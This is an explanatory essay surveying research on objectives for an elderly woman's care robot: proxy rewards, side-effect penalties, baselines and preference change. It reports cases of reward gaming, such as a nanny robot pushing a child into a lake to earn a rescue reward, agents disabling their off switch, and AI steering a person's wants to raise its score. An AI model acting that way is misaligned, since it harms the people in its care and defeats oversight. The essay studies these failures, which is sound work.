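The agent is right about three of the four states, so it passes any test that allows a disagreement rate of a quarter, but it then causes a crash. A single wrong state is a smaller proportion of the total when there are more states. Ada's 20 yes-or-no factors have about a million combinations, so a robot could agree with her on more than 99.9999 per cent of them and still aim for the worst one.

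Perfect states give some protection. If people give K states a perfect score and use at least three different scores overall, Theorem 4.2 raises the threshold to (K + 1)/N. A catastrophic robot has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, because otherwise it could settle on a state that people consider perfect. If Ada would give 1,000 of the million states a perfect score, the robot would need 1,001 mistakes, or about 0.1 per cent. In a version where states vary continuously, a catastrophic set of scores can pass any test that allows some error, because the mistakes can form a spike around the worst state that is too narrow for the test to detect.

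These results are weaker than they may sound. Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one bad set of scores could pass the test, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover every incomplete proxy of a certain kind. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spike is not very natural. It would be odd for a robot to learn Ada's preferences correctly in a million situations and also conclude that lying injured on the bathroom floor is ideal for her. They also acknowledge that estimating the chance of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of scores.

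The results are more useful for judging how much a test can prove. Even if a robot's scores usually agree with human welfare in ordinary states, that does not limit how much harm it could do. A strong optimiser seeks out the states with the highest scores, and a score may be that high because the robot is badly wrong about the state.

### Listing every factor with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also consider a robot whose objective includes everything people value but trades one factor against another at different rates than people would. Their Theorem 6.1 concerns states in which no factor can rise unless another falls. If the possible values of the factors are bounded, then for any of these states, even the one people like least, there is a proxy objective that rises with every factor and can lead the robot there. In their example, the objective of an agent running a restaurant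 includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

For Ada, the least valuable state of this kind has all the resources in one factor, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), where her true utility is 10. Less extreme proxies can also be bad. Suppose the designers include all four factors but treat one point of safety as worth ten points of any other factor. The robot then ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), where Ada's true utility is 12.8. This is lower than the 14.1 she got from the robot that ignored company and choice.

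A worried family could easily ask for weights like these without intending anything extreme. So adding a missing factor protects it only if its weight is roughly right, and nobody can measure the right weight, just as nobody can measure the right deduction for interrupting Ada's phone call.

### Packing for a trip that never happens

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a proxy that rewards a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. They use a three-state example to show how a slight mistake of this kind can produce the worst possible result.

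Suppose the three states are ordinary days, packing days and trips to the seaside with Ada's sister. An ordinary day is worth 0, a packing day is worth −1 because Ada hates packing, and a trip is worth 20. On each ordinary day there is a 1 in 30 chance that her sister is free and packing can start the next day. On a packing day, the robot can either finish the packing, so that the trip follows, or leave it unfinished, so that Ada spends another day on it. After the trip, ordinary days begin again.

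If the robot always finishes the packing, a full cycle lasts 32 days on average and brings 19 points, or 0.59 a day. If the designers reward packing with +1 instead of −1, because packing leads to trips, the robot gets 21 points per cycle from finishing, or 0.66 a day. But it can get 1 point a day by having Ada pack forever, so it never lets her leave. Her real average is then −1 a day, the lowest possible in this example.

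In general, Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy as a mixture:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state measures how much reward is likely to follow from it, compared with the average. A packing day has high value because a trip comes next. Here β is the share of the proxy that comes from value, and is unrelated to Cross and colleagues' test. The main theorem is that when β is at least some fixed amount, however small, a robot that maximises the proxy stays in the unpleasant middle state if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities to reach it are rare enough.

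A robot can easily make this kind of mistake when it learns from people's choices. If Ada chooses packing over television because she is looking forward to the trip, the robot may infer that she enjoys packing. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning from choices makes this error when people judge each step by where it leads. They also describe a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others in which an agent trained with a learned reward function played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

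The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding state that leads to them is easy to stay in. They imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The AI is rewarded each time a patient resists the urge for a minute, so it keeps assigning one-minute exercises and never moves on to the longer ones that would cure the patient. A company would notice and fix this fault, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the system might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix.

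### Weak robots and short periods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that the robot eventually raises the proxy as high as possible, that there is no uncertainty about what its actions do, and that nothing else changes the state. Neth points out that results about the long run do not show how soon the harm arrives.

The robot's speed matters a great deal to someone aged 81. If the robot begins from the first start and adds a tenth of a point to both safety and medicine every week, Ada's true utility peaks after 20 weeks and falls below its starting level after about 37. If it adds a hundredth of a point a week, she is better off than at the start for seven years. A robot that can never raise either factor above 5 would stop at her best state and do no harm.

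In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. Under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any such objective causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

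In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which would probably fall over and lie there. That is harmless compared with a catastrophe on the scale they have in mind, but the robot could fall on Ada. For a frail person, accidental harm from an incompetent robot may be more urgent than harm from a competent one pursuing the wrong objective.

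A robot also doesn't have to be very intelligent to reduce an unlisted factor to its lowest level. If it controls the front door and the telephone, it could deprive Ada of most of her company within a day by keeping the door shut and not putting calls through. The theorems therefore give reason to worry about even a simple robot with this much control over her life. They give less reason to worry about a sophisticated robot that can only talk and fetch things, unless it is good at persuading her.

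Theorem 1 assumes that lowering an unlisted factor always frees resources for a listed one, which may not hold in Ada's flat either. Her visitors also notice when she is ill and pick her up when she falls, so fewer visits might make her less safe. A robot that maximises safety would then have a reason to encourage some visits. But it would protect her company only while visits made her safer, and it could stop encouraging them once a bathroom sensor detected falls more reliably.

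Other people may also help maintain the factors the objective leaves out. Ada's sister will keep phoning, and Ada's daughter will object if the robot sends her mother's friends away. Neth accepts that a robot's lack of control might prevent the worst outcome, but thinks it unwise to rely on this, because outside changes can also make a proxy that was working well harmful. If Ada's sister dies, for example, a robot that had safely ignored Ada's need for company may now be taking away most of the company she has left.

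## What "maintain" asks for when the world keeps changing

Even if the designers had a complete and correctly weighted measure of Ada's welfare, telling the robot to maintain her welfare would be ambiguous, because Ada's life changes whether or not the robot does anything. Her friends move away, her joints stiffen, and she has good months and bad ones.

### A level, an improvement or a minimum

Suppose Ada's welfare is 6 out of 10 when the robot arrives, and the robot can choose among four plans for the next six months.

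| Plan | Monthly scores | Total | Rises only | Rises minus falls | Months below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good start | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4, 4 | 44 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Ups and downs | 4, 7, 4, 7, 4, 7 | 33 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Late recovery | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8 | 28 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Each way of scoring favours a different plan. If the designers reward the level of Ada's welfare each month, the robot picks the good start, which has the highest total. If they reward improvements, it picks the ups and downs, since it earns 3 points every time she recovers and loses nothing when she sinks again. Subtracting the falls removes that incentive, but the changes in between then cancel out, leaving only the last score minus the first, so the robot picks five bad months followed by a good one. If the designers ask it to keep her at 5 or above, it picks the steady plan.

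In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) show how badly a reward for improvement can go wrong. They imagine a robot nanny that scores −0.2 when a child is in the water and 0.5 when it has rescued the child. Leaving the child on the bank scores 0, while pushing the child into a lake and pulling the child out scores −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so a robot that is confident of the rescue pushes. The 0.5 is a reward for the rescue rather than for the child's welfare, and a child who has just come out of a lake is no better off than one who never went in. Ada's robot would have the same incentive to hide her glasses if it earned a point whenever it found them.

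Yun and colleagues propose scoring whole sequences of events and taking the robot's responsibility into account. Averaging the scores doesn't work, because rescuing a child who is already in the water averages 0.15, and so does rescuing the child, pushing it back in and rescuing it again. A function that tracks blame does better, giving 0 for the single rescue, −0.1 for the repeated one, and −0.15 for going home while the child is still in the water. But each function they try has only some of the properties they want, and one of those properties, that nothing later can make up for the loss from a bad action, is doubtful for Ada. If causing pain counts as a bad action, the robot could never lead her through the painful exercises that keep her walking.

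With a minimum, the robot gains nothing by letting Ada's welfare fall so that it can raise it again. The designers still have to decide how firmly to enforce the minimum. Suppose the robot loses 100 points if her welfare drops below 5 and earns 1 point for each chore. If neglecting her would let it finish more than 100 extra chores, it will neglect her. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies this problem in a small simulated world where an agent should bring people water in time but also earns rewards for its own task. A fixed penalty can protect the people if it is large enough and the agent's other rewards are bounded. Balogh prefers a veto, which rules out any action that falls below a threshold for the worst-affected person, however rewarding the action is. If no action reaches the threshold, the veto permits only those that come closest. The robot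 would need this rule because old age could take Ada below any fixed minimum, and it should still do the best it can for her then. The veto's guarantee depends on a correct model of each action's consequences, which nobody has for Ada.

### Ada's arthritis and three baselines

Ada has arthritis in her knees. When the robot arrived, she could walk for 30 minutes. Two years later she can walk for 20, partly because the robot leads her through exercises every morning. If it had never done anything, she would now manage 10. But she now relies on the robot and has given up her old exercise class, so if it stopped today she would soon be down to 5.

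Whether the robot has maintained Ada's ability to walk depends on the baseline, the state used to judge whether a change is a harm or a benefit. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The table applies them to Ada, assuming the robot loses points only when her walking falls short of the baseline.

| Baseline | Ada's walk | Permits | Forbids | Demands |
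|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her condition at the start | 30 minutes | Any treatment that gets her back to 30 | Letting the arthritis take its course | Winning back 10 minutes |
| If the robot had never acted | 10 minutes | Letting her slide from 20 to 10 | Stopping altogether, which would take her to 5 | Enough help to keep her at 10 |
| If the robot stopped now | 5 minutes | Stopping at any time | Any action that leaves her worse off than stopping would | Nothing |

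The first baseline penalizes the robot for a disease it did not cause, which gives it a reason to press treatments on Ada that she has already refused. The second rewards the robot for slowing the decline, but does not penalize it for then wasting most of that gain. The third compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it never penalizes doing nothing. The robot could abandon Ada without penalty, even though its help has left her less able to cope alone.

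*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure an agent's impact and constrain its behaviour, not to judge how well it performs. Ten minutes of walking is a reasonable line for deciding whether the robot has harmed Ada, but a poor target for a robot that is supposed to care for her. The paper also describes Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always leaves the decision to a human. For Ada's robot, the baseline would be how she would be doing if her carer had made every choice. That is a higher standard than doing nothing, since a good carer would have kept up the exercises, but the robot would have to predict the carer's choices.

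### Rules against disturbance

The oldest of these methods uses rules instead of scores. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to put Asimov's law in a form that a planning program could follow. In one of their examples, a software robot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up on tape.

They define two kinds of rule, each applied to some condition C:

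- dont-disturb(C): if C holds at the start, it must still hold after every action.
- restore(C): if C holds at the start, it must hold again when the plan is finished, unless the order itself requires C to be false.

The start is when a person gives the order, so a robot under a dont-disturb rule has to avoid creating new violations but does not have to correct old ones. If a private file is already open to everyone, the robot may leave it that way. A robot that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb rule, which means the rules can never contradict one another.

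A dont-disturb rule overrides a direct order, so a program told to free disk space should refuse if the only way to do it is to delete documents. Restore rules cover tidiness, such as closing drawers and hanging up telephones, and an order overrides them. The robot therefore leaves a drawer open if it can't carry out an order otherwise.

For the documents, the rule is that every file must still exist or have a copy on tape. Before the program adds an action to its plan, it checks whether any effect of the action would break a dont-disturb rule. If so, it has four possible repairs. Suppose the robot's rule is that Ada must have her telephone within reach or be wearing her alarm. She asks the robot to move her armchair to the radiator, which, as before, would put the telephone out of reach.

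- Disavow: if the telephone was already out of reach when she gave the order, moving the chair takes nothing away, and the robot can go ahead.
- Confront: if an effect happens only under some condition, the robot makes sure that the condition is false. The telephone ends up out of reach only if it stays on the side table, so the robot first moves it to the radiator.
- Evade: the robot makes the other half of the rule true by getting Ada to put on her alarm.
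- Refuse: the robot drops the action and looks for another way to warm her, such as a blanket.

In the documents example, the program cannot disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start. It also can't confront the effect, because deleting a file removes it under all conditions. It can either copy the file to tape before deleting it, which is evasion, or refuse to delete it.

This method is easy to understand, and it handles the telephone well once somebody has written the rule. But its priorities are strict, so designers can't give a condition an intermediate weight. If they make "Ada does not go out on ice" a dont-disturb condition, none of her wishes can outweigh it, and if they make it a restore condition, any order outweighs it. Weld and Etzioni chose this hierarchy partly because a planner that weighed outcomes against one another might have to examine every possible plan.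 They left trade-offs as an open question.

A modern robot would probably receive such rules in ordinary language, and it may not follow them. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) describes trials with a real robot arm on five household tasks, including sorting, laundry and cooking. The robot succeeded in 91.6 per cent of trials with ordinary instructions, but in only 12.4 per cent when the instructions told it what not to do, and in none of the 50 cooking trials of that kind. Further training on such instructions raised its overall success with them to 88.8 per cent, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. Even so, a robot that breaks about one prohibition in nine should not be used near Ada's gas cooker.

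### Preventing harm by other people

So far, the rules restrict only what the robot does. Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction, and Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves. To express this in their notation, they simply add a name to each rule, so that the robot can enforce it on itself, on one particular person or on everyone. But they give three reasons why vigilance is troublesome.

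The robot does not know what other people are trying to do and can't easily tell when they have finished, so its tidying may work against them. If Ada leaves a half-completed jigsaw on the table to answer the door, a robot that restores the table to its earlier state will put the pieces back in the box. People would also find a vigilant robot extremely annoying. Finally, a robot with incomplete information can always look for more dangers, so it might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether somebody is about to do something it could prevent.

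Researchers can now test the first problem more directly. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to play the resident of a home where a robot sometimes acts without being asked. In one case, the resident is about to put a laptop on the desk, but the robot has already moved it to the sofa. The resident may move it back, accept the change or skip that part of the plan. Such tests can show how often a robot's guesses clash with a resident's plans, but a simulated resident's reactions are weak evidence of how much Ada would resent those clashes.

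Weld and Etzioni also assume that the robot knows everything relevant about the initial state, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that it is the only cause of change. All three assumptions are false in Ada's flat. Weld and Etzioni name the static world and complete information as the most important assumptions to relax.

### Penalties for changes nobody asked for

Later researchers wanted a method that did not need a separate rule for each thing worth protecting. Since an optimising robot may run down whatever its objective leaves out, they looked for a general penalty on side effects that designers could add to any task. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples that such a penalty should distinguish. A robot crossing a room should go round a vase that stands in its way, but a robot making an omelette should still break the eggs. Their general form is:

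total reward = task reward − β × (distance from the baseline)

The number β sets how much a disturbance matters compared with the task. Going round the vase takes only a little extra time, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the robot do it. The robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so it will break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the same penalty.

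The simplest way to measure the distance is to ask whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts how many possible states the robot can no longer reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

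If we ignore travel time, R is 1 for a state that the robot can certainly reach and 0 for one that it can't. Suppose Ada has two vases and the robot cannot mend them. There are four states, depending on which vases are intact, and at first the robot can reach them all. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two of the four, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75.

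Attainable utility preservation extends this from states to goals. The designers give the robot a set of n extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and it loses points when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the new reward as:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most reward the robot could expect on extra goal i if it started with a given action. λ plays the same role as β.

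Suppose the robot earns 7 points for carrying Ada's laundry straight across the room, which breaks a vase, and 5 for going round. It has three extra goals: putting flowers in the vase, lowering the blinds and sweeping the floor. Breaking the vase reduces the points it could earn for the flowers from 9 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the average change is 3. If λ is 1, the direct route is worth 7 − 3 = 4, so the robot goes round. If λ is 0.5, the direct route is worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

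The designers did not have to tell the robot that the vase was valuable. They hope that an action that ruins many goals, or even a single goal chosen at random, will usually also ruin the goals people care about.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid. The agent earns points for building or removing certain cells. Its reward does not depend on the green cells, so the experimenters measured side effects by how much the green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent. The penalty used only one extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration.

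In the one task where new cells kept appearing by themselves, the agent with this penalty earned 11 per cent more reward and caused 61 per cent fewer side effects than the same kind of agent without it. In another task, the penalty reduced side effects by only about a quarter. A cruder penalty for every difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than the main method in two of the three static tasks, but in the changing task the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. When λ was too large, the agent using the main method stopped moving.

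These results were good for 2020, but the method has not become standard in real robots. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that impact measures remain limited to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, mainly because they require the agent to observe the state. Ada's robot cannot observe most of what matters to her. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the method to software agents, with a penalty that grows after each observed failure and shrinks after safe actions. Adjusting the penalty this way is less attractive in a home, where the first failure could be a broken hip.

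Much of the interest has moved to agents built on language models. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether these agents cause unintended harm while doing ordinary software work with harmless goals. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly asked whether agents cause such harm when evaluating them, and much less when training them.

### Interfering and undoing

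A penalty for side effects can make a robot behave badly when the world changes on its own. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer who will eat it when it arrives. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can do so without touching the dish. But because eating is irreversible, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop anyone from eating it when the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utilities measured against the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

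Ada's robot would have the same reason to take away her sandwich. If the baseline is the state of the flat at noon, the robot also has a reason to stop her carer from throwing out old newspapers and to stop Ada from giving her piano to a niece.

Comparing the flat with how it would be if the robot had never acted solves this problem, because Ada would have eaten the sandwich anyway. But this comparison can also penalize the robot for succeeding. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a moving belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt.

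The same thing could happen with Ada's walking. Suppose the robot earns 20 points once for getting her to 20 minutes, and loses 0.1 points a day for each minute above or below the 10 she would have managed without it. It then loses 1 point a day for as long as she keeps walking 20 minutes. After 20 days the penalties cancel the reward, so the robot scores higher if it collects the 20 points and then lets her decline to 10 minutes.

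An obvious fix is to penalise only losses. With some versions of this penalty, the agent then left the vase alone. However, in a separate test where agents could disable their off switch to finish their task, those that lost points only for reducing what they could do, compared with doing nothing, disabled it. Agents that lost points for any difference from doing nothing left the switch alone. But penalising every difference also discourages improvements, and Ada has the robot to improve her life.

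The other repair is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalized for a change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues recommended this stepwise baseline, combined with either relative reachability or attainable utilities. It avoided both interference and undoing in their tests. To catch delayed effects, the robot also has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing more.

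Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gave an example where this fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. In Ada's flat, the robot could open the door to take in a parcel and then have no reason to stop the cat from escaping.

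Doing nothing can also be a terrible default. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where an agent that stops steering will crash. If harm is measured against that crash, spilling coffee on the seat doesn't count. Suppose Ada is halfway down the hall and leaning on the robot's arm. She would fall if the robot switched off now, so if harm were measured against that fall, the robot could bruise her wrist without penalty.

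Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, make a similar point about homes in general. A home cannot be reset, and cancelling a task does not undo what the robot has already done. A robot that abandons a job while carrying a full container still has to put it down safely. They argue that such obligations should last until the surroundings are safe, even if the robot has moved on to another task. A better default for Ada's robot would therefore be to help her to a chair and then stop. But the designers would have to work out how to stop safely during each activity, which is much of the work that a general penalty was supposed to save them.

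The method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. In simplified form, the extra reward is:

β × Σ F(i) × γ^N(i)

F(i) is the probability that somebody will later ask for task i, N(i) is the number of steps it would take, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A task that the robot has made impossible, such as putting flowers in a vase it has broken, adds nothing to the reward. On its own, this reward also gives the robot a reason to interfere when Ada tries to eat a sandwich, because an eaten sandwich is not available for any future task. The robot therefore compares its actual position with where a default course of action, such as doing nothing from the beginning, would have led. In a world without chance events, each task counts only for its value from the actual position or its value under the default, whichever is smaller. Under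 the default, Ada eats the sandwich, so the robot earns nothing by keeping it from her.

In small grid worlds, this was the only method tested that did well on both problems. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without the default and in none with it. Larger worlds would need an approximation that takes less computation. That approximation interfered in about 5 per cent of episodes and still caused an average of about one side effect per episode in the hardest world.

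The proof that the method avoids interference covers only environments without randomness. In those environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability measured against a baseline in which the robot never acted. In 2018, a robot with one version of that penalty put the vase back on the belt. The 2020 tests did not include the belt, so the new method may have the same fault. The paper also assumes that someone supplies the default course of action, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline.

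### Counting what other people can still do

All these measures depend on what the robot itself can reach or achieve. If the robot moves Ada's telephone to the top of a cupboard, where she can't reach it, the penalty is tiny because the robot can take it down again in seconds.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, change whose prospects count. Some researchers make people's own power the robot's target, but this method keeps the robot's task and adds a term for how well others can expect to do after the robot has finished:

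total reward = α₁ × robot's own reward + α₂ × expected future reward of others

α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. In one experiment, two agents in a simulated workshop must each make a box, and both need the only key to the factory.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
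| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and the second can never finish. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and gains the second 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second's points a weight slightly above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first to the second without increasing their total.

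A small weight therefore prevents careless harm with little sacrifice, as when a robot puts the telephone back where Ada can reach it. A large weight can make things worse for somebody else. In another example, three agents are heading for an exit, and one of them owns a garden on the shortest path. The acting agent walks round the garden if its weight on the owner is 1, but if the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points for a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer route. Similarly, a robot that put this much weight on Ada might keep her tired daughter running errands.

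The formula can also express different meanings of "maintain". Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent choosing where to leave a doll that several others will each want to play with later. If the agent maximises their average prospects, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it prioritises the worst-off, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it only avoids making anyone worse off than at the start, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of them. The third version uses the starting state as its baseline, so in Ada's case it would penalise the robot for her worsening arthritis.

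This repair comes closest to what Ada needs, because it measures effects on her instead of on the robot. But it requires an estimate of how good each state would be for her, which the designers could not write down. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not dealt with how to obtain realistic estimates. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales, and that in some cases the robot can avoid the penalty for harming others by never finishing its task.

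They also assume that the other agents follow fixed habits. This may be roughly true when a robot cleans while everybody is out, but it isn't true of Ada. If the robot puts everything she needs within reach each morning, she will get up less often, and after a year she may no longer want to fetch things herself.

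## People whose wants change, sometimes because of the robot

In April Ada asks to go to the park almost every day. The robot never refuses, but it mentions that the pavement is wet or suggests tea first, and on most days she stays in. By October she has stopped asking. If the robot's objective is to give Ada what she wants, it now meets that objective when she stays home.

### Wanting less because one can get less

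A want that shrinks to fit what a person can get is called an adaptive preference. Jon Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have gone without for years may learn to want little, so counting their satisfied desires makes their lives look better than they are. Nussbaum shares this worry, which is one reason she asks what people are able to do. Adaptation is a problem for any desire theory based on what Ada actually wants, and it is also one reason her satisfaction score could recover after a loss.

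Wanting less is not always a mistake. An 81-year-old woman who still longed to run marathons would gain nothing from the longing. Ada's case is worrying because she could still walk to the park, and the robot's discouragement made her stop wanting to.

Her requests could also have stopped for other reasons. She may have slipped twice on the path and learned that it is worse than she thought. Her interests may have changed with age. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which older people increasingly put emotional value and close relationships first, so Ada might now prefer a long call with her sister. Or she may have talked with her doctor and decided to save her strength for the stairs. The robot's record of her requests would look the same in every case.

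Elster offered a rough way to tell adaptation from learning. A want that shrank because the person had fewer options tends to return when the options do, but a change that came from learning does not reverse. For a month, the robot could stop mentioning the wet pavement and offer Ada its arm every morning. If she starts going out again, she had probably adapted. If she doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have lost the strength or confidence to go out after six months indoors.

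### When the standard of judgement changes too

An ordinary reward function can't represent any of this, because it gives the same event the same score however Ada has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that can, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. It describes the person by a "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. Each of the AI's actions can change both the world and this state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any event, even one that happens when the person is in a different state. For example, the reward function Ada has in April can score what the robot does in October.

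The designers could instead treat Ada's cognitive state as another fact about the world, like the position of her armchair, and keep a single reward function that depends on it. They would still have to decide whether to score a day indoors in October by her April preferences or her October ones. Such a function is most naturally read as using her October preferences, which already makes that choice.

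Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The decision about the walk is ambiguous in this sense. If the robot only had to decide whether to salt the path, and Ada would want it salted in both April and October, there would be no ambiguity.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

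The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

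Suppose the designers decide that the robot should maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob still has his original outlook. By the second video he is a conspiracy theorist, so that video and every later one score 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI never shows them | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
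| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the AI does best by changing Bob. The original Bob would have scored ten steps of this treatment at −1,000, but his judgment counts only for the first step.

According to Carroll and colleagues, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, even if the numbers are right, requires two assumptions: that satisfaction adds up over time, and that 100 points for one Bob are worth the same as 100 points for the other. Philosophers dispute both. Saying that the original Bob should have scored the first video low enough to prevent the change doesn't help, because if he may adjust his scores to get his way, so may the other Bob, and each could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's.

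Ada's robot could reach the same result with less extreme numbers. Suppose she gives it 3 points for each day it helps her go out, since some walks are cold and tiring. If it steers her away from the door instead, she gets cross and gives it −5 a day, but after 60 days she stops wanting to go out and gives it 8 points a day for tea and the radio. Over a year, helping earns 1,095 points and steering earns 2,140. The totals are equal at 156 days, so the robot steers her away only if it plans further ahead than that.

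Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions, predictable effects and no way to return to the original function once it has changed. If the average satisfaction available after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction at each moment will always cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

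A short planning horizon keeps a robot from pursuing slow schemes like the 60-day one, but it also makes the robot ignore delayed costs. In another of the paper's examples, a system that looks only one step ahead recommends clickbait because people enjoy it at first, and ignores the trust it loses later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this, but no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

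### Holding Ada to her first wants

The designers could instead record what Ada wants on the day the robot arrives, and judge everything afterwards by that record. The robot would then gain nothing by changing her later judgement, so it should have no reason to change it. This works with original Bob, and the AI leaves him alone.

This approach goes wrong if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first asks him what he wants. The AI then shows him conspiracies indefinitely, and if he ever returns to his earlier outlook, it tries to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking again at intervals may not help, because once Bob is locked in, he will repeat that he wants to stay as he is. Ada would have the same problem if the company replaced her robot in October. The new robot would ask what she wants, hear nothing about the park, and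 treat staying in as her standard from then on.

An AI that judges outcomes by a person's original wants can also cause those wants to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it, and scores each further period as a poet at −10. An AI that follows his original ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he gets.

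### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which resemble ones earlier researchers proposed or used. They relate the first in the table to recommender systems that receive a reward for each click.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does with Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist | Unwanted influence |
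| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Turns him into one, even if there is only one step | Unwanted influence |
| Initial | Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a theorist if he started as one | Lock-in, and sometimes unwanted influence |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | No improvement on how he would have developed, and unwanted influence in Derek's case |
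| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the AI may not alter how his judgement develops | Leaves him alone | Excessive inaction |
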